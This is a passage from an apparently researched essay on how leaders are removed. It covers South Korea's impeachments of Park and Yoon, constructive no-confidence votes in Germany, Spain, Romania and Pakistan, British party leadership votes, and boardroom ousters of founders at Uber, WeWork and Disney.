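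The prime minister, Hwang Kyo-ahn, took over the same day. The president of the Constitutional Court retired at the end of January, leaving eight justices. All eight voted to remove Park on 10 March 2017, according to Verfassungsblog's *Impeaching Remnants of the Authoritarian Past* (2017). Another justice's term ended three days later. Park left the presidential residence two days after the ruling, and Moon Jae-in, her opponent in 2012, won the election in May.

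### Two votes on Yoon

Late on 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. South Korea's constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it. That night 190 members got into the chamber and voted unanimously to demand this. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it, but he still commanded the armed forces.

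The opposition parties had 192 seats, so they needed eight of the 108 members of Yoon's People Power Party to impeach him. At the first vote, on 7 December, the party walked out. Only three of its members voted, and the speaker closed the session because 195 ballots could not produce the required 200 votes. Members vote on impeachment by secret ballot, which is supposed to protect defectors from reprisals, but the walkout meant that anyone who stayed to vote was visibly disobeying the party. Being absent also had the same effect as voting "no", because the threshold is based on the total membership.

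The next day Prime Minister Han Duck-soo and the leader of Yoon's party announced that Yoon would take no further part in state affairs and would leave office early. No law provided for this, and Yoon accepted his interior minister's resignation the same day. On 12 December he promised on television to fight to the end. The Assembly voted again on 14 December and impeached him by 204 votes to 85, with at least 12 defectors from his party. His powers passed to Han that evening.

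### Empty seats on the court

The Constitutional Court had only six justices when it received Yoon's case, and removing him required six votes. Three justices chosen by the Assembly had retired in October, and the Assembly had not replaced them. Before they retired, The Korea Herald's editorial *Follow custom* (2024) blamed the main opposition Democratic Party for the delay in choosing successors, although the two big parties also disagreed about how to divide the seats.

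The law required seven justices to hear any case. The court could sit with six only because it had suspended that rule in October, in a case described in The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Grants Injunction in Favor of Broadcasting Commissioner Lee Jin-sook*. Lee, a broadcasting regulator appointed by Yoon, had been impeached by the opposition and risked staying suspended indefinitely if the court could not hear her. Her petition allowed the court to keep hearing cases, and it later removed Yoon.

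Removal takes six votes however many justices are sitting, so an empty seat has the same effect as a vote for the president. Four justices must side with the president to prevent removal on a full court of nine, but one is enough on a court of six. If each justice independently had a 90 percent chance of voting for removal, nine justices would remove the president about 99 percent of the time, eight about 96 percent, and six about 53 percent. Real justices deliberate together on the same evidence, so the gap would be smaller in practice, but the president would still be much better off needing one justice than four.

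The Assembly chose three new justices on 26 December. Han, as acting president, refused to appoint them until the parties agreed, and the next day the Assembly impeached him too, with 192 votes. The parties disputed whether that was enough, because impeaching a president takes 200 votes, impeaching a prime minister takes 151, and Han was both prime minister and acting president (The Korea Times, 2024). The speaker applied the lower figure. The finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, became acting president and appointed two of the three justices on 31 December, which brought the court to eight justices.

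Choi did not appoint the third nominee, Ma Eun-hyuk. On 27 February the court ruled that this was unconstitutional but set no date for the appointment (International IDEA's *Constitutional Court rules acting president had duty to fill court vacancy* (2025)). Choi never appointed him. On 24 March the court dismissed Han's impeachment, with only one of eight justices voting to uphold it (Asia News Network's *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo* (2025)), and Han returned as acting president after 87 days. Four justices found that he had acted unconstitutionally in refusing the appointments (JURIST's *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president* (2025)), but Choi had already filled two of the seats.

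If the speaker had required 200 votes, Han would have stayed in charge and could have kept all three seats empty. Two of the six remaining justices were due to retire on 18 April 2025, which would have left four, too few to remove anyone. Yoon would have remained suspended while his own prime minister governed, possibly until the presidential term ended in 2027.

An acting president can also try to fill a court with allies. After Yoon's removal, Han nominated two justices to the seats that fell vacant in April, and the court suspended the nominations eight days later (The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Suspends Effectiveness of 'Korean Judge Nomination' After 8 Days*).

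Legislatures can also stall a court. In 2024, Taiwan's legislature passed a law requiring the Constitutional Court to have ten sitting justices, then rejected the president's nominees when only eight were left. The court stopped working until some justices decided, over three colleagues' objections, to resume without the required number (JURIST, *Taiwan Constitutional Court resumes operation following constitutive quorum controversies*).

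### The guards, the polls and the judgment

Suspension took away Yoon's powers, but he kept the official residence and his guards. On 3 January 2025 investigators arrived with a court warrant to detain him for insurrection. South Korea can prosecute a sitting president only for insurrection or treason. Guards and soldiers blocked the way, and the investigators left after more than five hours. They had asked Choi to order the guards to cooperate, but he did not. On 15 January they returned with about 3,000 police officers. The guards put up little resistance, and the investigators took Yoon into custody.

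When a court extended Yoon's detention a few days later, his supporters stormed the courthouse. In March another court cancelled his arrest, according to the Associated Press' *Yoon Suk Yeol removed as South Korea's president over short-lived martial law*, so he waited for the judgment at home.

His party had recovered by then. Gallup Korea put its support at 24 percent just after the impeachment and 39 percent in mid-January, slightly ahead of the Democratic Party. Support for removing Yoon fell from 75 percent to 57 percent over roughly the same period. If the final decision had been the Assembly's, five changed votes would have saved him. The justices did not answer to voters or party leaders, which is probably the best argument for letting a court decide when the leader still has a loyal following.

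The court heard 16 witnesses in 11 hearings and then deliberated for 38 days (Hong, 2025, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). On 4 April all eight justices voted to remove Yoon. Their 114-page judgment dealt with seven procedural objections and five charges. Yoon claimed that he had declared martial law only as a warning about the opposition's obstruction. The court agreed that the opposition had failed to seek compromise, but held that a president may declare martial law only in an actual crisis that the police cannot handle. The presidential office lowered its flag within 20 minutes of the ruling (Won, 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). Yoon moved out a week later, and his rival Lee Jae Myung won the election on 3 June.

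### What the criminal courts have done since

Removal also ended Yoon's immunity from other charges. Prosecutors have brought ten criminal cases against him, and eight were still unresolved at the start of December 2026 (Hwang 2026, *Two years after martial law*). In the most serious, a court sentenced him to life in prison on 19 February 2026 for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, prosecutors are asking for the death penalty, and the appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027.

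On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut another of Yoon's sentences from 30 years to 23, for sending drones into North Korea to provoke a response that would justify martial law (The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026)). A month earlier, judges had upheld a suspended sentence for false statements in his 2022 campaign. If that conviction becomes final, his party must repay 39.7 billion won in campaign funds (Jung's *Yoon loses appeal in election law case* (2026)). In November the Supreme Court confirmed his acquittal on a perjury charge because the evidence was too weak (The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026)).

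On 9 July 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence for Yoon, whose offences included using the presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). This ruling has the most direct bearing on future removals because it gives later guard commanders a final judgment that ordering guards to resist such an arrest is illegal.

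The criminal cases also show why removal needs its own procedure. The Constitutional Court decided in 111 days whether Yoon could remain president. The first insurrection verdict took more than 14 months, and the appeal is still open two years after he declared martial law.

### Design and luck

Suspension was probably the most important feature of the South Korean design. In the ten days before it took effect, Yoon could in principle have declared martial law again, and the only safeguard was his party's promise to keep him away from state business. Once suspended, he could not command the army, appoint justices or dismiss the ministers who were cooperating with investigators.

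The 180-day deadline put much less pressure on the justices than upcoming retirements did. Hong notes that lawyers generally treat the deadline as advisory, and the court has left some other cases undecided for more than five years, according to Financial News (2026). The justices ruled on Park three days before a colleague's term ended and on Yoon two weeks before two colleagues left. A drafter who wants a binding deadline has to specify whether the leader returns to office or stays suspended when the court misses it. Brazil and South Korea show that someone gains from delay under either rule.

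A rule can require judges to publish their reasons and votes, though it cannot make them agree. When the court ruled on President Roh Moo-hyun's impeachment in 2004, it did not disclose how each justice had voted. In Yoon's case, the public could see that some justices disagreed with colleagues about the procedure but still joined them on removal. Six votes would have been legally enough. But a 6–2 split that matched who had chosen each justice would have given Yoon's supporters a reason to call the judgment political, though nobody can say whether they would have acted on it.

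The security forces cooperated more because of circumstances. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force at the Assembly, and the guards gave way only after their chief had resigned and the police had arrived in far larger numbers. The constitution did little to help, and the guards kept protecting the suspended president after he had lost the power to command them. A rule could transfer command of the guards to the acting president on the day of suspension and require the acting president to enforce court warrants.

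Some of the rest was luck. The opposition was only eight seats short of two-thirds. Yoon committed his offence in front of the whole country, so the court had relatively few facts to establish. Choi appointed two justices after Han had declined to appoint any.

### The case against automatic suspension

Roh's impeachment is the strongest example supporting Madison's argument. On 12 March 2004 an opposition-controlled Assembly impeached him, mainly for remarks in support of his own party before a parliamentary election. He lost his powers immediately, before the court had ruled, although about 70 percent of South Koreans opposed the impeachment. In the April election voters gave his party a majority. On 14 May the court found that he had broken the law, but not seriously enough to justify removal, and he returned to office after 63 days of suspension.

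The danger is greater for lower officials, because a simple majority can impeach them. The Assembly impeached Lee Jin-sook two days after she took up her post as broadcasting regulator. The justices split 4–4, two votes short of removing her, and she went back to work after 174 days. Hong counts 22 impeachment motions that the opposition started against officials in Yoon's government. Even a motion with no chance in court can disable an agency for months. ConstitutionNet's *In South Korea, concern grows over weaponized constitutional court* reported a worry in 2024 that a court without enough justices would prolong the suspension of anyone already impeached. So a party that controls the accusations and some of the court's seats can extend a suspension by leaving those seats empty.

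A two-thirds threshold limits this abuse but doesn't eliminate it, as Roh's impeachment showed. Suspending only the powers a leader could use to block the case, and giving the court a short deadline, should reduce the damage further. Bulgaria's court must rule within a month, and Angola allows 120 days for the whole process. Such deadlines work only if the court has enough judges. In Germany, constitutional judges whose terms have ended stay in office until their successors arrive, so nobody gains much by delaying an appointment.

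It is harder to decide how many votes should be needed to suspend an acting president. If a simple majority is enough, as it was for Han, a party with 151 seats can suspend one successor after another until it gets one it likes. If two-thirds is required, an acting president loyal to the suspended leader can refuse to fill the court, and there is little anyone can do about it. The simplest solution is to have the legislature's choices for the court take effect automatically after a few days, so the acting president cannot block them.

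## Naming a successor and blocking dissolution in votes of no confidence

South Korea needed an acting president because its legislature could impeach Yoon without choosing who would govern next. A constructive vote of no confidence avoids this problem by having legislators choose a successor in the same vote that removes the government, whereas an ordinary vote of no confidence decides only whether the government should go.

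Both differ from a vote of confidence, which heads of government request themselves, at a time they choose, often to bring wavering allies into line. *Constitutional parliamentarism in Europe, 1800–2019*, a study of the rules in every European country, treats the no-confidence vote as mainly a tool of the opposition and the confidence vote as a tool of the incumbent. Incumbents can still misjudge when to call one. The French prime minister François Bayrou asked for a confidence vote over his debt plans in September 2025 and lost by 364 to 194.

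An ordinary vote of no confidence is hard to win against a government whose majority holds together. In October 2026 the Czech opposition tried to bring down the prime minister, Andrej Babiš, over the budget deficit and his conflicts of interest. It got 83 votes and needed 101, according to the Associated Press' *Czech Prime Minister Andrej Babiš’s government survives no-confidence vote* (2026). The choice between an ordinary vote and one that must name a successor matters when the government has lost its majority but its opponents have nothing in common except wanting to remove it.

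### The German and Spanish rules

Germany had that problem in the last years of the Weimar Republic. On 12 September 1932 the Nazis and Communists, who could never have governed together, joined in a vote of no confidence in Chancellor Franz von Papen, which passed by 512 to 42. Papen had put a signed order dissolving parliament on the desk of the presiding officer, Hermann Göring, who pretended not to see it until the vote was over. The dissolution stood anyway, and Papen stayed in office as a caretaker.

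The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949) addresses both parts of that episode. Under Article 67, the Bundestag, the lower house, can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of all its members, and it must wait at least 48 hours between the motion and the vote. Under Article 68, a chancellor who loses a confidence vote can ask the president to dissolve the Bundestag, but the right to dissolve lapses as soon as the Bundestag elects another chancellor.

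Spain copied the idea in 1978 and made it stricter. A tenth of the deputies must sign the motion, and it must name a candidate. At least five days must pass before the vote. Deputies who sign a motion that fails cannot sign another in the same session. Article 115 of the constitution bars the prime minister from proposing a dissolution while a motion is pending.

| Country | Votes to remove | Successor named? | Wait before the vote | Can the leader dissolve parliament first? |
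|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Majority of all members | Yes | At least 48 hours | Only after losing a confidence vote, and if the president agrees |
| Spain | Majority of all members | Yes | At least 5 days | No |
| Pakistan | Majority of all members | No | 3 to 7 days after members table the motion | No, once members have given notice of the motion |
| Romania | Majority of all members of both houses | No | 3 days | No; only the president can, after failed attempts to form a government |
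| United Kingdom | Majority of those voting | No | None in law | Yes, by asking the monarch |

### Barzel, Kohl and Sánchez

The Bundestag first used Article 67 in April 1972. Several deputies had left Chancellor Willy Brandt's coalition over his treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland, and the Christian Democrat leader, Rainer Barzel, believed he had the 249 votes he needed out of 496. Most of the coalition's deputies stayed in their seats and did not vote, so that anyone who wanted to defect would have to do so openly. Barzel got 247. At least two deputies he had counted on did not vote for him in the secret ballot, and East Germany's former spy chief, Markus Wolf, later confirmed that his service had paid one of them, Julius Steiner, 50,000 marks. A secret ballot protects members who take bribes as well as those who defect on principle.

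The next day the Bundestag split 247 to 247 on the budget of Brandt's own office, and although he was still chancellor, he could not govern. In September he deliberately lost a confidence vote so that the Bundestag could be dissolved, and in November his party won its best result up to then. A bare majority of legislators might have removed a popular chancellor, but the no-confidence motion fell two votes short, and voters got the chance to decide instead.

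Ten years later Helmut Kohl succeeded where Barzel had failed, because the leaders of the liberal FDP changed sides. The party left Helmut Schmidt's government in September 1982 and agreed to back Kohl. On 1 October he won 256 votes, seven more than he needed. His own party had 226, so at least 30 came from the FDP, whose 53 deputies were badly split. Schmidt was more popular than Kohl, and many Germans thought the FDP had betrayed the voters who elected it to govern with Schmidt. Kohl took office the same day but still wanted an election to settle the matter, so he arranged to lose a confidence vote in December. He won the election the following March.

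An even smaller group, the five deputies of the Basque Nationalist Party, decided Spain's only successful motion. On 24 May 2018 a court found that the governing People's Party had benefited from a corruption scheme. The Socialists, led by Pedro Sánchez, filed a motion the next day, although they held only 84 of the 350 seats. On 1 June Sánchez won by 180 votes to 169, with one abstention. The Basque deputies voted for him, nine days after helping Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy pass his budget. Without them, Sánchez would have had 175 votes, one too few. Rajoy could not call an election to stop the motion. He could have resigned, which would have ended the motion and reopened the choice of a successor, but he did not. Sánchez took the oath on 2 June.

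### What the successor rule buys and what it costs

The benefit is that the country never lacks a government with full powers. Romania, which has an ordinary vote of no confidence, was an example of the alternative in 2026. Prime Minister Ilie Bolojan led a four-party coalition that raised taxes and froze public wages to cut the largest budget deficit in the European Union. In April the Social Democrats, the biggest party in the coalition, demanded that he resign and withdrew their ministers when he refused. They then joined the far-right AUR in a motion against him. According to the German broadcaster DW, a mainstream pro-European party had never before combined with the far right to bring down a Romanian government.

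The motion passed on 5 May with 281 votes, 48 more than it needed, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian PM Ilie Bolojan’s government falls after losing no-confidence vote* (2026). Only four members voted against it. Bolojan accused its sponsors of having no plan for a new government, and he turned out to be right. President Nicușor Dan refused to accept any cabinet that included AUR, and he ruled out early elections, in which AUR stood to gain. Coca-Constantinescu's *Romania dispatch* reports that the currency fell sharply and the state's borrowing costs rose.

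Bolojan's ministers stayed on as caretakers with limited powers. Dan's first nominee for prime minister never presented a cabinet. The second lost in parliament in June because he needed 233 votes and got 189, with 23 against and most members abstaining (Mcgrath and Alexandru 2026, *Political crisis deepens as Romanian lawmakers reject new government*). By July the caretaker period was close to the 2009 record of about 71 days (Mediafax 2026, *Ilie Bolojan, la zece zile de intrarea în istorie*). A third nominee also failed. On 20 October parliament approved a minority government under Luca Niculescu, an independent diplomat, by 280 votes to 58 (Xinhua 2026, *Urgent*). That was 168 days after it had removed Bolojan, and the Social Democrats again supplied the decisive votes.

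Under the German rule the 281 would have needed a common candidate, and they had none. Bolojan would presumably have kept his office and his full powers, but he would have led a minority government that could not count on passing a budget. Romania would have avoided the long caretaker period but probably not the deadlock. Part of the delay also came from Romania's requirement that a new government win a majority of all members before it takes office. In Sweden a candidate becomes prime minister unless a majority of all members votes against. The June nominee, with 23 votes against him, would have passed under that rule unless enough of the members who abstained had opposed him instead.

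The successor rule can keep a leader in office when most legislators want him gone but disagree on who should replace him. In November 2024 German Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition collapsed, leaving him with 324 of the 733 seats in the Bundestag. His main opponent, Friedrich Merz, needed 367 votes to replace him and could not get them without the far right, which he had ruled out working with. Scholz could therefore choose when to hold the confidence vote that would lead to an early election. He first proposed mid-January and moved the vote to 16 December only under political pressure. He lost, as he intended, and Germany held the election in February.

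Israel's version requires more from challengers than Germany's. A faction has to submit the proposed government's guidelines and its full list of ministers, with each minister's consent, according to The Times of Israel's *How constructive no-confidence votes could lead to government’s replacement*. During the pandemic, opposition leader Yair Lapid tried to replace Benjamin Netanyahu this way. He needed the votes of 61 of the 120 Knesset members, and the motion failed after Benny Gantz, whose party held 14 seats and sat in Netanyahu's government, refused to support it (The Media Line's *Israel’s Opposition Leader Fails to Get Knesset Backing for No-Confidence Motion*).

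A named successor does not always have a working majority either. The parties that elected Sánchez agreed on little beyond removing Rajoy. Parliament rejected his budget in February 2019, and he had to call an election. Challengers also file motions they know they will lose, because the debate gives them publicity. Spain has had six motions of no confidence since 1978, including one in 2020 in which the far-right Vox won only its own 52 votes.

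Belgium has a weaker version of this rule. If a majority of its lower house removes the government without proposing a successor, the king may dissolve the house. Opponents who agree only on removing the leader can therefore still do so, but they risk having to face the voters themselves.

### Whether constructive votes keep governments in office

The best statistical evidence supports a limited version of the claim that the constructive vote of no confidence stabilises governments. *Party-system polarisation, legislative institutions and cabinet survival in 28 parliamentary democracies, 1945–2019* (Bergmann, Bäck and Saalfeld, 2022) followed 752 cabinets using survival models, which estimate how conditions raise or lower the risk that a cabinet will fall at any given time. It found that strong extreme parties raise the risk that a cabinet loses office between elections, and that the constructive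 vote softens this effect. The rule was designed to address this problem, which Weimar Germany had, so it seems to help most where its designers intended. Less intuitively, the study also found that when extreme parties are strong, cabinets are safer in countries where a new government does not have to win a vote before taking office.

Improta (2022), in *L'elisir di lunga vita?*, also found that constructive votes make governments last longer, but only by preventing endings that politicians choose, such as a coalition breaking up. This makes the finding more believable, because we wouldn't expect the rule to prevent endings caused by a scheduled election or a prime minister's death.

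Neither study can fully separate the effect of the rule from other characteristics of the countries that chose it. Only a handful of democracies have constructive votes, and Germany also had a few large, disciplined parties for decades, which could explain much of its stability. Rubabshi-Shitrit and Hasson also point out in *Government Termination and Government Stability* that a lasting cabinet does not necessarily govern well. For example, Brandt's government in the summer of 1972 would count as a surviving cabinet.

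### Removing Imran Khan

Imran Khan, a former cricket captain, became Pakistan's prime minister in 2018 with a narrow majority that depended on several small parties. By early 2022 inflation had hurt his standing, and he had fallen out with the army's leaders, who many Pakistanis believed had helped him into office. On 8 March opposition members filed a motion of no confidence, which needed the votes of 172 of the National Assembly's 342 members.

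The constitution gave the speaker, a member of Khan's party, 14 days to convene the Assembly. He took 17, saying the chamber was in use for an international summit. Members tabled the motion on 28 March, and 161 voted to let it proceed. Two days later the MQM-P, an ally of Khan's with seven seats, changed sides. Its departure and those of other small parties gave the opposition a majority.

The vote was due on 3 April. Instead the deputy speaker, Qasim Suri, dismissed the motion as part of a foreign plot. He relied on an article of the constitution that obliges citizens to be loyal to the state. Khan claimed that the United States wanted to remove him, and cited a cable in which Pakistan's ambassador described a conversation with an American official. The United States denied the claim. Minutes after the ruling, Khan announced that he had advised the president to dissolve the Assembly, and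 the president did so the same day.

Pakistan's constitution bars a prime minister facing a pending motion of no confidence from advising a dissolution. If the motion was void, Khan was free to advise one. An election would then have followed within 90 days, and Khan would have stayed in office until a caretaker took over.

The Supreme Court took up the case that day. On 7 April all five judges who heard it ruled the dismissal and the dissolution unconstitutional. They restored the Assembly, ordered it to meet on 9 April, and barred the speaker from ending the session before the vote. Khan's allies filled that day with speeches. Late in the evening the Islamabad High Court and the Supreme Court opened their doors, which observers took as a warning that judges would act against anyone who defied the order. Shortly before midnight the speaker resigned rather than hold the vote, and an opposition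 member took the chair. The motion passed in the early hours of 10 April with 174 votes, two more than it needed, and Khan became the first Pakistani prime minister to lose office this way.

On 11 April the Assembly elected the opposition leader, Shehbaz Sharif, as prime minister, also with 174 votes. Pakistan does not require a constructive vote, but Khan's opponents had already agreed on a successor, so the office was not vacant for long. Most of Khan's party resigned from the Assembly in protest, giving up seats they could have used to obstruct a government with a two-vote margin.

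Khan lost office, but his following grew. His supporters filled the streets within hours of the vote. In July his party won 15 of 20 by-elections for the assembly of Punjab, the largest province. In October Khan stood in seven by-elections for the National Assembly at once and won six. He survived a shooting at a rally in November.

His removal may have unintentionally helped him. Annual inflation rose from about 13 percent when he left office to 38 percent in May 2023, and Sharif had to answer for it. Had Khan served his full term, he would probably have had to defend those prices to voters. Nobody can tell how much of his political recovery came from this and how much from anger at how he lost office.

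Paramilitary troops arrested Imran Khan in May 2023, and crowds attacked army buildings before the Supreme Court ruled the arrest unlawful. In August a court sentenced him to three years for concealing the sale of state gifts, and he went to prison. In the ten days before the election of 8 February 2024, courts convicted him in three more cases, over the diplomatic cable, state gifts and his marriage. Judges later overturned the cable and marriage convictions. In January 2025 another court sentenced him to 14 years for corruption.

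His party also lost the right to use its cricket bat symbol on the ballot, which mattered because many voters cannot read. Its candidates therefore ran as independents. They still won about 93 of the 266 directly elected seats, more than any party, amid widespread allegations that officials had altered results against them. Sharif's party won 75, and he formed another coalition and returned as prime minister.

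The removal worked by the test of effective authority. The decision stood because the new coalition held together and the courts and army accepted the result. Khan was popular with the public, but the outcome depended on a few dozen legislators from small parties. The removal did not settle who should lead the country, and the state then used arrests and ballot rules to contain Khan, who kept winning votes. A removal power can end a popular leader's tenure without easing the dispute over that leader's place in politics.

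Khan's defenders could fairly argue that an election was the more democratic answer. Dissolution lets voters decide, and the threat of it discourages legislators from toppling a government for their own advantage. But Khan chose dissolution after he had lost his majority, and used it to cancel a vote that the constitution required. An automatic election after every removal would let voters decide without letting the leader choose the timing.

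### Winning a party's vote and still losing office

British prime ministers lose office to their own party more often than to parliament. Conservative MPs voted on Margaret Thatcher's leadership in 1990 and Boris Johnson's in 2022, under different rules. The 1990 rules required a challenger, so a vote against Thatcher was also a vote for someone else, much as in a constructive vote. By 2022 the party used an ordinary vote of no confidence. If 15 percent of its MPs asked for one, all its MPs voted on whether they had confidence in the leader, and the party held a contest to choose a successor only if the leader lost.

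Thatcher had won three general elections when her former defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, challenged her in November 1990. She got 204 votes to his 152, and 16 MPs abstained or spoiled their ballots. To win outright she needed a lead of 56 votes, 15 percent of the 372 Conservative MPs, and she was four short. If two MPs had switched from Heseltine to her, she would have won. She announced that she would fight the second ballot, then saw her cabinet ministers one by one. Most told her they would support her but she would lose. She resigned the next morning, 22 November. John Major, who had stayed loyal to her in the first round, entered the second, beat Heseltine and became prime minister.

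Johnson's result looked better. On 6 June 2022, after the police had fined him for breaking his own lockdown rules, he won by 211 votes to 148, and the party's rules protected him from another vote for a year. But about 150 of the 359 Conservative MPs probably held government posts. If all of them backed him, only 61 of the other 209 did. The party lost two by-elections on 23 June. On 5 July, after Johnson's office had given a false account of what he knew about complaints against a colleague, the chancellor and the health secretary resigned within minutes of each other. More than 50 ministers and aides had also resigned by 7 July, when he announced he would resign, 31 days after winning the vote. He stayed as caretaker prime minister until September.

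A majority was enough to keep the title of party leader, but governing took ministers willing to serve and nearly all of the party's votes in parliament. The ballots also let ministers see how many colleagues wanted a change. After Johnson's, they knew that at least 148 MPs did, so the risk of resigning alone was much smaller. Theresa May also won her ballot, by 200 votes to 117 in December 2018, but lost power more slowly, announcing her departure five months later.

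Johnson could still ask the monarch to dissolve Parliament, a move Thatcher's rivals had also feared. Parliament had restored that power to the prime minister in March 2022. On 6 July MPs on a committee pressed him about whether he might call an election instead of resigning. He did not ask for a dissolution, and by then he could hardly have found enough ministers to fight an election.

### Who controls the calendar

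A removal rule is weak when the person it targets can decide whether the vote happens, when it happens, or whether the voting body still exists by then. Canada's prime minister Stephen Harper needed control only over the timing. In late 2008 the three opposition parties held 163 of the 308 seats in the House of Commons and had agreed to replace him with the Liberal leader, Stéphane Dion. Harper first put off the confidence vote by a week, to 8 December. On 4 December he asked the governor general, who represents the monarch, to suspend parliament until late January, and she agreed. Over the break the Liberals replaced Dion, whose public defence of the plan had gone badly. Their new leader let Harper's budget pass, and Harper governed until 2015. The opposition lost both its majority and its named successor because it could not make the vote take place.

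The Canadian and Pakistani cases suggest fairly specific repairs. Pakistan's rule against dissolution covered the right period, but the seven-day limit for the vote began only when members tabled the motion, and the speaker controlled when they could table it. The limit should start when members file the motion, and the house should meet automatically if nobody convenes it. The ban on dissolution should also cover suspending the session, or a leader could suspend it to avoid the vote, as Harper did. If the presiding officer refuses to hold the vote, another member should be able to take the chair at a fixed hour, without waiting for a court. Pakistan's Supreme Court acted within four days, but a slower or friendlier court would have let the dissolution stand.

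Such a freeze could let opponents keep a leader from ever calling an election by filing one motion after another. Spain limits this by barring the signatories of a failed motion from signing another in the same session. Poland makes deputies wait three months before filing a new motion unless at least a quarter of the lower house signs it.

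## Ousting a founder through shares and board seats

A prime minister who expects to lose a vote of no confidence may try to delay it or dissolve parliament. A founder with supervoting shares doesn't need to do either, because the founder casts most of the votes.

Normally only the directors can dismiss a chief executive, so an investor who wants to remove one has to persuade the current directors or get the shareholders to replace them.

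A company's charter and bylaws determine how long it takes to replace its directors. If every director stands for election each year, challengers can take over at one annual meeting. A classified board divides the directors into groups, usually three, and only one group stands each year. If a board of nine has three groups, challengers who win every contest hold three seats after one meeting and six after the next, so the chief executive gains at least a year. Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile takeover bids in the United States from 1996 to 2000 and found no case in which a bidder had beaten an effective classified board by winning two elections.

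Written consent works much faster. Where the charter allows it, shareholders with enough votes can remove or elect directors by signing a document, without a meeting. Many listed companies forbid this, which gives their boards time to prepare a defence.

Running rival candidates is expensive, so unhappy shareholders sometimes organise a withhold campaign instead, asking others to withhold their votes from a sitting director. Under the traditional American rule, the candidate with the most votes wins, so an unopposed director needs only one vote, and a withhold campaign can embarrass a director but not unseat one. Many large companies now have a stricter rule. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, a director needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, according to its *Corporate Governance Guidelines*.

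### What ten votes a share does

If a founder owns a fraction *e* of a company in ten-vote shares and all the other shares carry one vote, the founder has 10*e*/(10*e* + 1 − *e*) of the votes. A founder with 13 percent of the equity has 1.3/2.17, or about 60 percent, of the votes. The founder has a majority as long as *e* is more than one eleventh, or about 9 percent.

The founder also bears little of the cost of a bad decision. Suppose a project would reduce the company's value by $1 billion but is worth $200 million to the founder personally, perhaps in fame or in benefits to another business. A founder who controls the company with 13 percent of the shares would lose $130 million on them and still gain $70 million overall. Someone who needed half the shares to control the company would lose $500 million and would probably drop the project.

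Directors can rarely protect themselves from a shareholder with a majority of the votes. They may have the legal right to dismiss a founder who is also chief executive, but a founder with a majority can then replace them, within hours if the charter lets shareholders act by written consent. In May 2018 the directors of the American broadcaster CBS tried to escape the control of the Redstone family company by giving new voting shares to all shareholders. The new shares would have cut the family company's share of the votes from nearly 80 percent to under 20. The family company had just rewritten the bylaws to require the support of 90 percent of the directors for such a step. The two sides settled in September, and CBS never issued the shares.

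### Kalanick at Uber

Travis Kalanick built the ride-hailing company Uber into one of the most valuable start-ups in the world. In February 2017 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, wrote that managers had ignored her complaints of sexual harassment, and other scandals followed. On 13 June Kalanick went on indefinite leave. A week later two partners from Benchmark, a venture capital firm and one of Uber's largest shareholders, brought him a letter from five investors asking him to resign. The five owned more than a quarter of the shares but held about 40 percent of the votes, because some had supervoting shares.

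The investors' forty percent of the votes was not enough to remove Kalanick. Together with his co-founder Garrett Camp and Ryan Graves, an early executive, he probably had the votes to resist. He also had the right to fill three board seats. But Uber was losing billions of dollars a year, and he would have had to raise more money while its main backers were publicly calling for him to leave. He resigned within hours of the investors' demand.

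Travis Kalanick lost his job as Uber's chief executive but kept his votes and his right to fill three board seats. He took one of the seats himself. In August 2017 Benchmark sued him for fraud, saying it would not have agreed to create the seats in 2016 if it had known what he was concealing. On 29 September, a month after Dara Khosrowshahi had taken over as chief executive, Kalanick gave the other two seats to Ursula Burns, a former head of Xerox, and John Thain, a former head of Merrill Lynch. Uber said the appointments were a complete surprise.

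Four days later the board approved changes that depended on a large investment by SoftBank, a Japanese technology group. Every share would carry one vote, and the board would grow to 17 seats, which would make Kalanick's three much less influential. The deal closed in January 2018, ending his power to interfere seven months after the investors had secured his resignation in a day. Benchmark dropped its lawsuit, and Kalanick sold almost a third of his stake for about $1.4 billion. He left the board at the end of 2019, after selling the rest.

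### Neumann at WeWork

Adam Neumann, a co-founder of the office-rental company WeWork, had better legal protection than Kalanick because he held a majority of the votes and could have replaced the directors. SoftBank had invested in WeWork in January 2019 at a valuation of $47 billion. When WeWork published its prospectus for a public offering in August, investors objected to its losses, to Neumann's private dealings with the company, and to his shares, which carried 20 votes each. WeWork cut this to ten votes. By mid-September its advisers were discussing a valuation of well under $20 billion, and it postponed the offering.

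Banks had promised WeWork a $6 billion loan if the offering raised at least $3 billion, so the company lost both sources of money and expected to run out of cash within months. SoftBank and several directors pressed Neumann to leave. On 24 September he resigned as chief executive and agreed to cut his votes per share from ten to three.

In October 2019 SoftBank agreed to rescue WeWork in a deal that also removed its founder, Adam Neumann, from the board. In return, he could sell SoftBank up to $970 million of his shares, and he would receive a $185 million consulting fee and about $500 million in credit to refinance his debts. WeWork dismissed about 2,400 employees the next month. In April 2020 SoftBank withdrew from the share purchase, and Neumann sued. A settlement in 2021 let him sell roughly half as much stock as the original deal allowed. A founder who knows this may want to be paid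 before giving up any control.

### Eisner at Disney

Michael Eisner had run Disney since 1984, but he was not its founder and owned only a small part of it. Roy Disney, Walt's nephew, and another director, Stanley Gold, resigned from the board in late 2003 and campaigned for shareholders to withhold their votes from Eisner. At the annual meeting on 3 March 2004, shareholders withheld about 43 percent of the votes cast on his election (45 percent in a later count). Eisner had no opponent, so he kept his board seat.

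That evening the board replaced Eisner as chairman with another director, George Mitchell, although shareholders had withheld about a quarter of the votes from Mitchell too. Eisner remained chief executive for 19 more months. In September 2004 he said he would leave when his contract ended in 2006, but he left in September 2005, after the board chose Robert Iger as his successor that March.

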